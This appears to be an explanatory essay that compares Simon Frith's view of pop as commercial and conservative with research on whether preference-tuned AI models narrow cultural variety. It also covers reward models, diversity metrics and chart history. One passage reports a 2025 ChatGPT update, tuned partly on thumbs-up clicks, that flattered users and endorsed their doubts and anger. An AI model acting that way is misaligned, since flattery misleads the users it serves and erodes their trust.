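# Simon Frith's account of pop music and whether AI trained on popularity makes culture more alike

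## The comparison and the terms it needs

The sociologist Simon Frith describes pop music as the work of professionals who write for everyone, sell for profit and take few musical risks. The usual explanation for this caution is the size of the audience, since a song that has to please everybody can't puzzle many of them. Companies that build AI systems for text, music and images now face a similar pressure. They pool large numbers of judgements about which outputs people like, then adjust the system to produce more of what people liked. Some researchers fear that such systems will make culture more uniform, as critics accuse pop of doing. The effect could also be larger, because a single cautious system may write for millions of people, while a cautious song is one among many. Whether the fear is justified depends on whether popularity narrows what musicians and machines produce, and on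 how alike the two cases are.

### From base model to tuned model

A generative model is a system that learns patterns from many examples and produces new text, music or images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that has processed enough Romantic English poetry to write new poems in that style. Developers first train a model on billions or trillions of texts, pictures or recordings. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which is a generative model that has had this first training but has not yet been tuned to please or assist people.

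A base model for text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook on tuning, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives an example using the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

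Much of that difference comes from two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. In preference tuning, the model learns from comparisons made by raters.

A rater compares two AI-written replies and says which is better. Lambert gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in neat rhymed couplets and the other built on the fish's three-second memory. There is no correct answer, which is why people are asked. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, the rater chats with a model, sees two possible replies and marks a point on an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The scale has no midpoint, so raters can't declare a tie. (Arena, a public site where visitors compare replies from anonymous models, does allow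 ties.) Before training on the eight-step ratings, the researchers reduced each one to A or B, so the model was not trained on how strong the preferences were.

Preference data record which of two or more outputs a person or an AI judge chose as better. An AI judge is another model that developers use in place of a human rater. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human choices are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI choices are consistent but biased, so an AI judge's biases appear throughout the data.

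Preference tuning is further training that makes a model produce more of the kind of output that raters preferred or that a reward model scores highly. A reward model is a program trained on preference data to predict how much people will like an output. Developers use one because tuning requires scores for far more outputs than raters could read. In the standard version, the model being tuned writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

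### What "popularity" can mean

Popularity-weighted training is any training in which widely liked examples count for more. The term covers three practices, which differ in whose preferences they use.

One practice is selection, in which developers choose or weight training examples by plays, likes or scores. *Emu* (2023) describes how the developers of Meta's image generator began with billions of pictures. Automatic filters cut these to a few hundred million, and further filters, including the number of likes, left 200,000. Human annotators then reduced the pool to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography picked the final 2,000. Popularity therefore helped determine which pictures people judged, but the final choice depended on the judges' idea of a good photograph.

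Another practice is pooling, in which a reward model merges many raters' choices into one predicted score, which hides a lot of disagreement. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and the raters often disagreed. Reward models' scores matched average human opinion less well on answers that divided people, and also on answers that people rated about equally good. A reward model can therefore score one answer much higher than another when the raters as a group had no real preference.

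Developers can also learn from live use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT that April added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks the clicks probably contributed, along with other changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious use of such feedback in Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found two signals reliable enough to help select training examples: whether a person carried on chatting within ten minutes, and whether they gave a thumbs-up. Trained annotators' comparisons remained the main reward because user behaviour was too noisy. The team also limited any one character to 3% of the training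 conversations "regardless of popularity", roughly as a radio station might limit its biggest star's airtime.

The practices sometimes overlap. The image service Midjourney returns several pictures for each request and uses the user's choice to tune its model, so the user acts as the rater.

A choice between two outputs gives different information from a sales figure. Someone who buys or streams a song picks it from everything on offer, often knowing what other people picked, and can also pick nothing. A rater, who is often paid, sees two outputs and says which is better even if both are dull. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen.

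Head-to-head ratings and sales can rank the same works in opposite orders. Suppose one listener in twenty adores a record and the other nineteen would mildly prefer something blander. The record loses nineteen out of twenty head-to-head ratings, but it may well outsell its rival because only the listener who adores it buys anything. A reward model could therefore put minority tastes at a greater disadvantage than a market does, so findings about hit charts do not automatically apply to reward models.

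Most of the evidence about AI and variety concerns pooled ratings. Researchers can download versions of some models from before and after each stage of tuning, but companies keep most of their usage data private.

### Three kinds of homogenisation

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to one request, or to many, differ from one another. Homogenisation is a fall in variety, either over time or relative to a stated comparison. It can happen within one model's outputs, between models, or in the culture at large.

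A single model can give similar answers each time it gets the same request. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but that figure only illustrates the scale, since answers to the same question will resemble each other whoever writes them.

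Different models can also give similar answers. Asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced 1,250 answers that formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A fairer test compares models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises one by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on standard creativity tasks, models' answers resembled each other substantially more than people's did, even after controlling for differences in how the responses were structured.

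The surrounding culture, meaning the stories, songs and pictures that people make and share, can narrow too, but the evidence for this is more indirect. When Doshi and Hauser gave writers ideas from a generative model, readers judged the individual stories more creative, but the stories were also more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), which reviews this experiment and a similar one, notes that both tested recruited people doing a set task, which gives limited evidence about people who choose their own tools and subjects. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the possibility of a loop in which models make their users more alike and later models train on the result.

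A single model's output, the combined output of several models, and the culture as a whole can differ in how varied they are. If ten models each repeat one song, but each a different one, a listener who uses all ten gets ten songs. If the models instead each offer the same ten songs, each model's output is more varied, but the listener still gets only ten. Even if all ten models write the same song, the culture need not narrow as long as musicians ignore them. Tests on models therefore cannot settle whether AI makes culture more alike, though they do bear on how much variety people receive when they ask a model for ideas.

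They also cannot show, taken alone, that popularity is the cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 after each stage of tuning. The models' answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data came in, and later stages added only a little. The researchers also fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model still wrote that time is a river in 48% of its attempts, and it took five to seven copies of such an implausible metaphor to change its output. Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning brings out and strengthens a sameness already present from pre-training. On that view, a base model and its tuned version differ partly in how readily they produce the answers that pre-training made likely, and preference tuning is less to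 blame than people usually think.

### Counting different outputs

Two measures recur in this research, and both require scoring how alike two outputs are. For text, researchers usually use a program that turns each output into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings, and then compare the lists.

Average distance is the simpler measure. It is the average score across all pairs of outputs, where a pair scores from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (nothing in common). Suppose a model writes 16 metaphors about time, 12 comparing it to a river and 4 to a weaver. If two metaphors with the same image score 0 and a river and a weaver score 1, then 48 of the 120 pairs score 1, and the average distance is 48/120, or 0.4.

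The Vendi score counts instead. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecologists, who do not want a wood full of sparrows to count as very diverse because of a few stray finches. They compute an effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common species that would give the same variety. For a set of $n$ outputs the score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

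where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between outputs, divided by $n$. In the toy case they are simply each group's share of the outputs. Shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give a score of 1.75, so twelve rivers and four weavers hold a little less variety than two equally common metaphors would. The score is 1 if all 16 outputs match and 16 if none resemble each other.

| 16 outputs | Average distance | Vendi score |
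|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| One idea twelve times, another four times | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Two ideas, eight times each | 0.53 | 2 |
| Eight ideas, twice each | 0.93 | 8 |
| Sixteen different ideas | 1 | 16 |

The bottom rows show why researchers like the Vendi score. Going from eight ideas to sixteen doubles the score but barely changes the average distance, which is already near its maximum. Real outputs partly overlap, so their scores are rarely whole numbers. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a variant of the score rated 73 AI-built websites as equivalent to about 12 distinct designs. The score rose to 16.3 when the comparison covered only a shallow crop of each page, so the count depends on what is compared.

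In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used both measures on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, taking 16 outputs per request across 15 tasks. Average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 in the tuned models, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. A score of 1.8 means that 16 outputs from a tuned model varied less than two unrelated answers would.

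Some of that drop is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes loses the variety among its wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and one tuned version 93%. On story writing, vocabulary became much more varied after tuning while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a reader checking only for repeated phrases would have missed the narrowing. Researchers also use different programs to score similarity, so one team's distances cannot safely be compared with another's. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, these measures can show that the range of answers has shrunk but not which points of view have gone.

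## Simon Frith's account of pop

In the early 1970s Simon Frith taught sociology at the University of Warwick and reviewed singles for the magazine *Let It Rock*. John Street, who later became a scholar of music and politics, took his course and read the magazine. In *Awards, prizes and popular taste*, Street remembers failing to connect the impartial tutor on Marx and Weber with the critic who championed Slade and Tammy Wynette. Frith had spent years defending singles that earnest rock fans looked down on, though his description of pop as commercial and conservative can sound like contempt.

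### The 2001 chapter

Frith's usually quoted description of pop comes from his chapter *Pop music* (2001) in *The Cambridge Companion to Pop and Rock*, which he edited with Will Straw and John Street. The chapter begins with Elton John singing "Candle in the Wind" at Princess Diana's funeral in 1997, in a version that became the biggest-selling pop single of all time. Some people thought a pop song was too vulgar for royalty and out of place in a church. Frith considers Elton John an appropriate choice, because Diana was a fan as well as a friend, and because his songs had given a generation a way to express its feelings.

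Frith explains that the song is a rock ballad, a form that John and the lyricist Bernie Taupin created in the 1970s by adding the rhythm and amplification of rock to the sentimental song. The music trade had been selling sentimental songs since the late nineteenth century, and John and Taupin kept their easy tunes, their self-pity and the way their pitch rises with the emotion. The rock ballad dominated Anglo-American pop for the rest of the twentieth century. It is a good example of what Frith means by musical conservatism, because John and Taupin made something new from a kind of song that had been around for most of a century.

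Frith calls pop a slippery concept and uses the word in two ways. In the wide sense, it means any music accessible to a general public, as distinct from classical and folk music, and includes rock, country, reggae and rap. In the narrow sense, it means music that has no community or subculture of its own and that its makers design to appeal to everyone. Such music, Frith writes, "doesn't come from any particular place or mark off any particular taste". Reggae, by contrast, comes from Jamaica, and people can learn something about a listener from their taste for heavy metal.

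Most of Frith's well-known claims concern pop in the narrow sense. He says its makers produce it "as a matter of enterprise not art" and have no serious ambition beyond commercial reward. In his view they are professionals, and listeners should judge them as craftspeople. Record companies, radio programmers and concert promoters provide the music from above, rather than musicians making it from below as they can in punk or folk. Frith also says that "in musical terms" pop is "essentially conservative".

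Some of that conservatism may come from the definition of pop. If critics file daring records under rock or art pop, the records left under pop will look timid. The early 1960s producers Phil Spector and Joe Meek made hits with dense orchestration and homemade electronic effects, and it would be odd to say they were not making pop. Frith's claim is easier to defend as a description of what the pop business usually rewards than as a rule about every pop record.

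### Which words are Frith's

Summaries of Frith often add a list of three characteristics: light entertainment, commercial imperatives and personal identification. Their writers seem to have taken the list from the opening pages of Rojek's *Pop music, pop culture* (2011), a sociologist's survey of the field. "Light entertainment" refers to pop's descent from easy listening. "Commercial imperatives" means that pop exists mainly to earn money. "Personal identification" means that listeners feel instant sympathy for stock characters in melodramatic situations, usually romantic ones.

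The commercial part of the list closely matches the 2001 chapter. Personal identification adds an explanation of how a song written for everybody can feel as if it is about one listener. This fits Frith's earlier essay on the history of the music industry, which describes how the electric microphone let Bing Crosby sing as though to one person at home, and how the star system sold performers as friends whom fans only seemed to know. So the list is probably a fair summary of Frith, though the wording may be Rojek's. Rojek may not endorse it either, since the sociologist Craig Calhoun praises him for challenging the usual ways of dividing the commercial from the authentic and the light from the serious.

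Frith's description of pop often appears beside Timothy Warner's remark that pop tends to reflect existing trends rather than progressive developments. The remark comes from *Pop Music – Technology and Creativity* (2003), Warner's study of Trevor Horn, who produced the Buggles and Frankie Goes to Hollywood. Warner also lists an emphasis on recording over live performance and a preference for danceable rhythms among pop's characteristics. He still takes pop's studio craft seriously, including the fade-out, which no live band can perform and which is harder to do well than it seems. Warner suggests that because a song that fades out never properly ends, the listener wants to hear it again and may buy it.

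Appeal to everyone, the profit motive and musical conservatism are Frith's own claims, while the remark about following trends is Warner's. Conservatism and trend-following are both kinds of caution, but they affect variety differently. Musicians who keep to old forms make music that changes little from one decade to the next, though the records of any one year may still differ from each other. Musicians who follow trends may change their sound every year, but the records of any one year will resemble each other because everyone is following the same trend.

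### Why record companies play safe

Frith attributes pop's conservatism to the way record companies handle risk. In *Sound Effects* (1981), he writes that they care more about avoiding a loss than about taking a chance on a profit, and would rather confirm people's tastes than disturb them. They therefore make records they know the public already wants.

To do that, they need a way to find out what the public wants. In his essay on the industry's history, Frith describes how they acquired one. Laing, another historian of the record business, dates the essay to 1987 and points out that by "music industry" Frith meant the record industry, so song publishers and concert halls appear mostly as they lose ground to it.

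Before the 1930s, publishers and showmen, who could watch audiences react, chose the songs. Record companies, run by engineers and stock-market speculators, mostly recorded what had already succeeded on stage. Record sales then fell from 104 million in 1927 to 6 million by about 1932, as the Depression cut spending and radio and talking pictures took much of what was left. The small companies failed, and the survivors tied themselves to radio and film. Radio had seemed to be destroying the record business, but it became the best way to advertise records.

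In that decade, Frith argues, the industry began to measure the popularity of music by record sales and radio plays, which changed what popularity meant. The new gatekeepers dealt with an anonymous market instead of an audience in front of them. To be popular, a song had to cross the boundaries of class and region, and Frith writes that "the secret of success was to offend nobody".

That rule follows much better from radio than from counting sales. A shop makes a sale whether or not the buyer's neighbours hate the record, but a radio listener who dislikes a song can turn the dial, and the station then loses that listener for the advertisements too. A reward model learns from rejections as well as choices, so in this respect it is closer to a radio programmer worried about losing listeners than to a record shop.

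Costs pushed companies in the same direction. Making the master recording is expensive and copying it is cheap, so once a record has covered its costs, profit grows quickly. Frith reports that in the late 1970s an average rock album cost $70,000 to $100,000 in studio time, extras such as strings could add $50,000, and promotion budgets started at around $150,000. At the low end, recording and promotion together cost $220,000 before pressing. That is $2.20 a copy if the album sells 100,000 and 22 cents if it sells a million. One album that sells a million therefore earns far more than ten that sell 100,000 each. By the end of the decade, company bosses were setting budgets at whatever they thought it would take to sell a million copies, and were unimpressed by half a million.

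This way of doing business favours performers who are already popular. Decca recognised this in the 1930s, when it began to advertise heavily and built its sales around stars such as Crosby. But Frith also says that companies in those years became less interested in serving existing tastes and more interested in creating new ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they record what the public already wants. The two claims are consistent only if creating a taste meant finding a new face and voice for a familiar kind of song, as it often did.

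Companies could also be wrong about what the public wanted. After Elvis Presley, they found that teenagers would buy huge numbers of records, and American sales rose from $277 million in 1955 to $603 million in 1959. The industry then settled into a formula of harmless fun and romantic self-pity. Frith thinks it took the Beatles to show how limited that market was, even commercially. Their audience crossed age and class lines and bought albums to play on good equipment. Companies could learn from the earlier sales figures which of the available records teenagers would buy, but not whether people would buy kinds of records that nobody had yet made.

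### Far more records than hits

Most records failed, so record companies cannot have been making only what they knew people wanted. Frith reports that 80% of the records released in the 1970s did not cover their costs. Record companies often say that only one release in ten succeeds, a ratio that Osborne, in *I Am a One in Ten*, traces back to at least the 1950s and finds still in use. Both figures are round numbers of the kind an industry repeats about itself, so they are better evidence that most records lost money than of the exact share.

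According to Frith, companies could not predict which records would sell. They had tried competing on price during the slump, but people would not simply buy the cheapest record. Disc jockeys and journalists, who did much to decide what the public heard, had interests of their own. Meanwhile, a company paid for its pressing plant, sales team and talent scouts whether they were busy or idle, so an extra flop cost it little. The sensible policy was to release far too many records, wait for the first sign that one was selling, then spend heavily on that one and let the rest disappear. Osborne quotes the writer Michael Jones, who says more bluntly that the industry lives with its failure rate because it can afford to.

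The record industry Frith describes was therefore fairly careless about what it released but cautious about which releases it spent money on. People who listened only to the radio heard a narrow selection, while someone browsing a record shop could also find the failures, some of which must have been odd. But Frith cites industry figures suggesting that the supply shrank from 4,000 to 5,000 new albums a year in the 1970s to fewer than 2,000 a year in the 1980s, when a recession led companies to concentrate on a few superstars.

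An unpopular record in 1975 still went on sale, so the public could judge it. Preference tuning has no close equivalent, because answers that a reward model scores low become rarer during training, and the public rarely gets the chance to disagree with the scores.

### Bold independents and cautious majors

The passage in *Sound Effects* about avoiding losses is part of a larger story Frith was summarising from historians of American pop. In that story, new music comes from small independent companies. Once it has proved popular, the major companies use their money to take it over and make it safe. Listeners grow bored until a new technology lets new companies in, and the cycle starts again. Researchers have since tested this cycle against the charts.

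By the time of the later essay, Frith had come to doubt the idea of a cycle of competition between major and independent companies. He thought it flattered a 1960s belief that some mass-produced music had somehow not been commercial. He also saw little sign that the two kinds of company were still competing, relying on the Finnish researcher Heikki Hellman. Hellman argued in 1983 that the cycle had turned into a symbiosis, with small companies serving as a test market in which the large ones could plan their output. In the 1970s the independents found new acts, the majors signed them, and the independents depended on the majors to manufacture and distribute their records.

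Punk did not follow the pattern of the cycle, although it looks like the next turn. The punk musicians who wanted to be stars signed to major companies, and the rest were no commercial threat to those companies.

Frith keeps the argument about costs and risk but gives up the idea that variety depends on brave outsiders. An independent that survives by finding acts for a major has good reason to look for acts that a major would want, so having many small companies doesn't guarantee varied music.

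### What musicians and listeners did with the machines

Frith's view of the industry was less gloomy than that of many critics on the left. Garofalo, who had published a Marxist history of the rock business with Steve Chapple in 1977, observes that *Sound Effects* described the industry in much the same terms as they had. But Chapple and Garofalo thought commerce had weakened whatever was anti-materialist in the music, while Frith allowed that commercial culture had its "civilising moments".

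Many of Frith's examples involve technology. He says companies use new devices to do old things more cheaply, and musicians and listeners discover what else the devices can do. Jamaican dub producers and New York hip-hop DJs treated a finished record as raw material. They cut it up, scratched it and mixed it with others, which challenged the idea that a record has a fixed form and an owner. Frith wrote that the most exciting music of the early 1990s should come from groups like Public Enemy, who relied on the latest studio equipment.

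Market research in 1984 suggested that 97% of British teenagers had access to a tape recorder and that 85% used one to record music. They taped their own compilations and carried them about on a Walkman. Record companies had not foreseen this and campaigned for a levy on blank tapes, on the theory that each one represented a lost sale. Frith thought instead that people were using music more flexibly, and that records were losing ground to computer games and video as much as to tape. He suggested that the inventions that catch on usually spread control of music more widely, at least for a while, and that this is why video tape succeeded and the video disc did not.

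Recording also widened the range of popular music, which one wouldn't expect from the maxim about offending nobody. Records can capture details of an improvised solo or the grain of a voice that a written score can't. Frith says recording allowed African American music to displace European art and folk music at the centre of Western popular culture.

Frith's most general point is that music is the final product of the industrial process, not its raw material. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to complain that industry takes music from people and sells it back to them, though he admits that he finds the complaint appealing, since singing still strikes him as the rawest kind of personal expression. Crosby's style needed the electric microphone, and the pop song lasted two or three minutes because that was what fitted on a 78 rpm disc. This makes it hard to say what commerce has taken away.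 The fear that AI will dilute human culture faces a similar difficulty, because the songs and stories that AI might dilute have already passed through studios, playlists and bestseller lists.

Frith did not think resistance always produced variety. In the 1980s several governments tried to protect their national music. The Dutch pressed a cable channel to give airtime to Dutch groups, Canada set quotas for Canadian records on the radio, and Sweden funded Swedish recordings with a levy on blank tape. More often than not, he writes, the resulting music was a local variant of a global style, and small countries really hoped for an international hit of their own. A quota can therefore put music from more countries on the radio without adding to the range of styles.

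### Whether pop progresses

Frith returned to pop's conservatism in a lecture on the history of pop, *Can Music Progress?* (Frith, 2007). He distinguishes five ways people tell that history and finds that only the industry's version implies improvement. In that version, recording technology keeps getting better, and marketing departments present every new release as an advance on the last.

The other accounts tend to describe decline or repetition. Critics who write about genres trace a style that emerges, reaches its perfect form, decays and is replaced by one that is no better. Sociologists tie music to youth and say people go on preferring what they loved in their teens. Biographers show performers getting duller with age. Those who write about classics treat a few great works as timeless, which leaves nothing for later musicians to improve on.

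Frith doubts that even the industry still believes its version. Old recordings were approaching half of all sales when he wrote, and he thought the iPod mattered more for replaying familiar music than for finding new music. He also argues that the principles of the music itself have changed remarkably little since recording began. Someone from the early twentieth century would still recognise most basic pop forms, though the volume would be unfamiliar. Critics had more often praised new rock bands for returning to the essence of rock and roll than for developing something new. The one exception he could think of in recent British music was the dance scene, where musicians sometimes pursued innovation for its own sake.

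Most of the lecture concerns how people talk about pop. Frith measures no songs in it, so his claim about unchanging principles rests on his own judgement, as someone who had listened to a great deal of music. In his account new genres keep arriving without making pop better, so he isn't claiming that pop lacks variety.

His earlier essay contains evidence of change that he leaves out of the lecture. After 1950, magnetic tape let producers join the best parts of several performances, have a singer accompany herself, and build a record out of events that happened in different studios on different days. Eventually, he says, pop records contained sounds that nobody had previously heard as music. Because the sound changed while the song remained much the same, a researcher who compares chord sequences and one who compares the texture of recordings could reach opposite conclusions about the same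 hits.

### Adorno's harsher version

The best-known argument that pop is all alike comes from the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who wrote it in 1941 during his exile in the United States, forty years before *Sound Effects*. In *On Popular Music*, Adorno calls standardisation the fundamental characteristic of popular music. The chorus has thirty-two bars, and the melody spans an octave and one note. Songs come in fixed types, such as the mother song, the novelty song or the lament for a lost girl. Even if there are adventurous chords in the middle, each part of a hit must begin and end on the simplest harmonies, so the listener always returns to something familiar.

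Adorno's test for this is whether a part can be replaced, not whether the music is simple. He grants that Haydn's melodies are mostly easier to follow than that of the hit "Deep Purple", and that Tin Pan Alley composers used more kinds of chord than the Viennese classics did. A theme in the first movement of Beethoven's Seventh Symphony gets its character from the music around it and would be insignificant on its own. In a hit, the start of the chorus could be swapped for the start of countless other choruses, and nothing else in the song would have to change. Frith gives no test this definite for his phrase "essentially conservative".

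Adorno also explains how the patterns arose. When one song had a great success, hundreds of others imitated it, and the most successful features hardened into rules. This process was competitive until a few large companies came to control the business. They enforced the rules and did not promote songs that broke them. Adorno notes that production costs can't explain this, since an unusual tune costs no more to write than a standard one. Frith's argument about risk provides a reason that Adorno's remark leaves out, which is that a company may lose an entire promotion budget by backing an unusual tune.

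Adorno thought listeners want a song to catch their attention but also to sound natural, like the hymns and nursery rhymes they grew up with. The industry satisfies both wishes with what he calls pseudo-individualisation, novelty that decorates the standard pattern without altering it. His main example is the jazz solo, which he thought had so little room within its fixed harmonies that the possibilities quickly ran out. The tuned models whose stories gained vocabulary but lost variety in meaning show a similar pattern, though nobody planned it to flatter readers, as Adorno's explanation would require.

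Adorno and Frith disagree most about the audience. For Adorno, a standardised song does the listening for its audience and trains people to respond automatically. Frith describes an audience that is hard to predict and that tapes, scratches and ignores what companies sell it. The failure rate seems to support Frith, because if listeners responded automatically, more than a fifth of records should have succeeded. But Adorno could reply that if all records are made from the same parts, luck or promotion may determine which ones succeed, so companies could fail to pick the winners even though the losers sounded just like them. Counting flops can't settle this question, which requires comparing the songs themselves or running an experiment that gives the same songs to separate audiences.

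### What sales show about value

Frith describes an industry that equates popularity with sales, an equation he does not accept. In the first chapter of *Performing Rites* (1996), his book on the value of popular music, he criticises scholars such as John Fiske for inferring too easily what people value from what sells. A sales figure doesn't show why someone bought a record or whether they enjoyed it, and most people have bought a hit that turned out to be dull. He agrees with Fiske that the many flops show how poorly companies control public taste, but disagrees that a flop is unpopular in every sense, because a record that sold badly can still widely influence other musicians.

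Frith wants scholars to study how people argue about music. As Street summarises the book, all engagement with popular music involves judging it, and much of the pleasure comes from judging it. Frith was the founding chair of the Mercury Music Prize, which a jury has awarded since 1992 to the British or Irish album of the year. In a footnote he says he learned much of what he knows about how people argue about music from the jury's quarrels over the shortlist.

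Street compares the Mercury Prize with the Brit Awards, which are mostly decided by a vote of about a thousand members of the music industry. Between 1992 and 2012, winners of the Brit for best album included Oasis, Dido, Adele and, twice, Coldplay. Mercury winners included Talvin Singh, Dizzee Rascal, Speech Debelle and, twice, PJ Harvey. Street argues that the design of such an institution helps determine what it values. The comparison gives some support to this argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the Mercury's organisers had their own aims. They wanted to interest well-off people with conservative habits in music they would otherwise miss, so they sought a spread of genres and had little reason to reward albums that were already selling.

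## Hit records since the 1950s

Frith relied on his own listening when he judged that the principles of pop had hardly changed. Other researchers have counted hits, traced the companies behind them and used software to measure how they sound. Most of them work from the weekly charts in the American trade magazine *Billboard*, which leave out nearly all the records that failed. The charts can therefore show whether successful songs became more alike, but much less about other recordings.

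### Counting companies and counting hits

The sociologists Peterson and Berger (1975), in *Cycles in Symbol Production*, studied the singles that reached the weekly top ten from 1948 to 1973. They measured market concentration by the share of hits that belonged to the four and the eight largest companies, and variety by how many different records reached the top ten in a year and how many of the artists were new there. Mall (2018), in *Concentration, diversity, and consequences*, gives their figures for the decade in which rock and roll arrived.

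| Weekly top ten | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Record labels with a hit | 11 | 46 |
| Share of the four largest | 76% | 34% |
| Share of the eight largest | 97% | 58% |
| Different records in the year | 66 | 92 |
| Artists new to the top ten | 38.8% | 73.1% |

The change in variety was probably larger than the table shows. According to *Lecture 3*, a set of university course notes on this research, companies in the early 1950s often released competing versions of the same song, a practice that died out later in the decade. So the 66 records of 1950 probably included fewer than 66 different songs.

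Mall describes how small companies broke through. As television competed for radio's audience, stations turned to more local and varied programmes. The new 45 rpm single was cheap to make and distribute. Meanwhile, the large companies dismissed rock and roll as a niche fad and kept investing in Broadway soundtracks, classical records and singers such as Frank Sinatra.

From their 26 years of data, Peterson and Berger inferred the cycle of small and large companies that Frith later described in *Sound Effects*. In their version, concentration and sameness grow over a long period, then give way to a short burst of competition and variety. The burst comes when small companies, which can survive on modest sales, begin to serve listeners whom the large ones have neglected. Peterson and Berger found that the market changed before the music did. This order matters because, if the music had changed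 first, new tastes might explain the new companies.

Rothenbuhler and Dimmick found the same relationship for 1974 to 1980, and others found it in Britain and the Netherlands. But 26 years is a short time to observe a cycle, and the later part of the original data fits the pattern badly. The Beatles arrived while the largest companies were regaining their share. Between 1970 and 1973 the number of firms with hits fell by 61%, yet variety stayed high.

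Counting different records is also a questionable measure of variety, because it shows how quickly hits replace each other, not how different they are. Ninety near-copies passing through the top ten would score higher than sixty songs with nothing in common. Adorno could have accepted every figure in the table and still argued that the songs had interchangeable parts. Later researchers tried to answer this objection by adding information about the songs. Peter Alexander, for example, scored hits on rhythm, form, harmony, melodic range and metre.

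### Large companies with many labels

The sociologist Paul Lopes (1992) examined the charts from 1969 to 1990. According to *Lecture 3*, the four largest companies' share of hit singles rose from 46.5% to 81% in that period, and the eight largest ended with 97%. New artists' share of charting singles still grew from the early 1980s and reached 49.3% by 1989–90, although the cycle theory predicts that such concentration fills the charts with familiar names. New wave first charted in 1978 and made up half of the top 100 singles by 1983. Rap made up 28% of singles by 1990.

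Lopes credited what he called an open system of production. In the older, closed system, a large company ran everything from the studio to the shop through one chain of command. In the open system, the large company owns several semi-independent labels, which make deals with small companies and outside producers. There were fewer companies in 1990 than in 1969 but more labels, so more people could decide to back a record. Frith, following Hellman, had similarly come to see small companies as a test market for large ones, though he was less positive about it.

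Lopes's figures can't isolate the effect of this reorganisation, because the ways of reaching listeners also changed. The television channel MTV, which started in 1981, gave new wave an audience that radio had neglected. Specialist record shops grew from 45% of the retail market in 1979 to 69% in 1988, and they had good reason to stock a wide range.

Dowd (2004), in *Concentration and Diversity Revisited*, tested both accounts on the years 1940 to 1990, measuring diversity by the number of new performers and new record companies. In the 1940s, when companies made their decisions centrally, high concentration reduced both numbers. As decentralised production spread, the effect of concentration shrank and eventually disappeared. The cycle theory therefore seems to fit the years it was based on better than later years.

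A more recent test gives the theory even less support. Kim and Askin (2024), in *Feature-Based Structures of Opportunity*, examined which kinds of chart preceded the arrival of new genres on the Hot 100, *Billboard*'s main singles chart, between 1958 and 2016. Market concentration had no statistically reliable effect after they controlled for other features of the market. Charts with a larger share of independent labels tended to be followed by slightly fewer new genres, the opposite of what admirers of small companies would expect. However, their data begin in 1958, so they miss most of the burst on which Peterson and Berger built their argument.

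Having many people who could each back a record without the others' agreement seems to have protected variety. A company that tunes one model on everyone's pooled ratings is closer to the closed system of the 1940s, however many competitors it has.

### Two measurements of the sound

New artists can make familiar music, so some researchers have measured the recordings themselves. In *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (2012), Serrà, Corral and colleagues analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010, both hits and non-hits. The recordings came from the Million Song Dataset, a public collection of software-generated descriptions of songs. For each beat, the dataset gives the notes of the twelve-note Western scale that are sounding, the timbre (the colour of the sound) and the loudness. The researchers turned these descriptions into code words, then sampled a million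 consecutive beats for each year.

The note combinations musicians used hardly changed. When Serrà and colleagues ranked the combinations by how often they occurred, the rankings for any two years had an average correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. The way one combination led to the next did change. The researchers drew a network that linked each combination to those that came after it, then measured how often two combinations that both linked to a third also linked to each other. This measure fell from 0.65 to 0.45, which means musicians were moving between combinations in fewer, more conventional ways.

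From 1965 onwards, timbre narrowed in a different way, with common timbres taking up more of the music and rare ones less. But the common timbres often differed from one year to another, and the rankings correlated at only 0.57 on average. Serrà and colleagues suggest that this turnover could hide the narrowing from listeners, who notice that the sounds are new but not that there are fewer of them.

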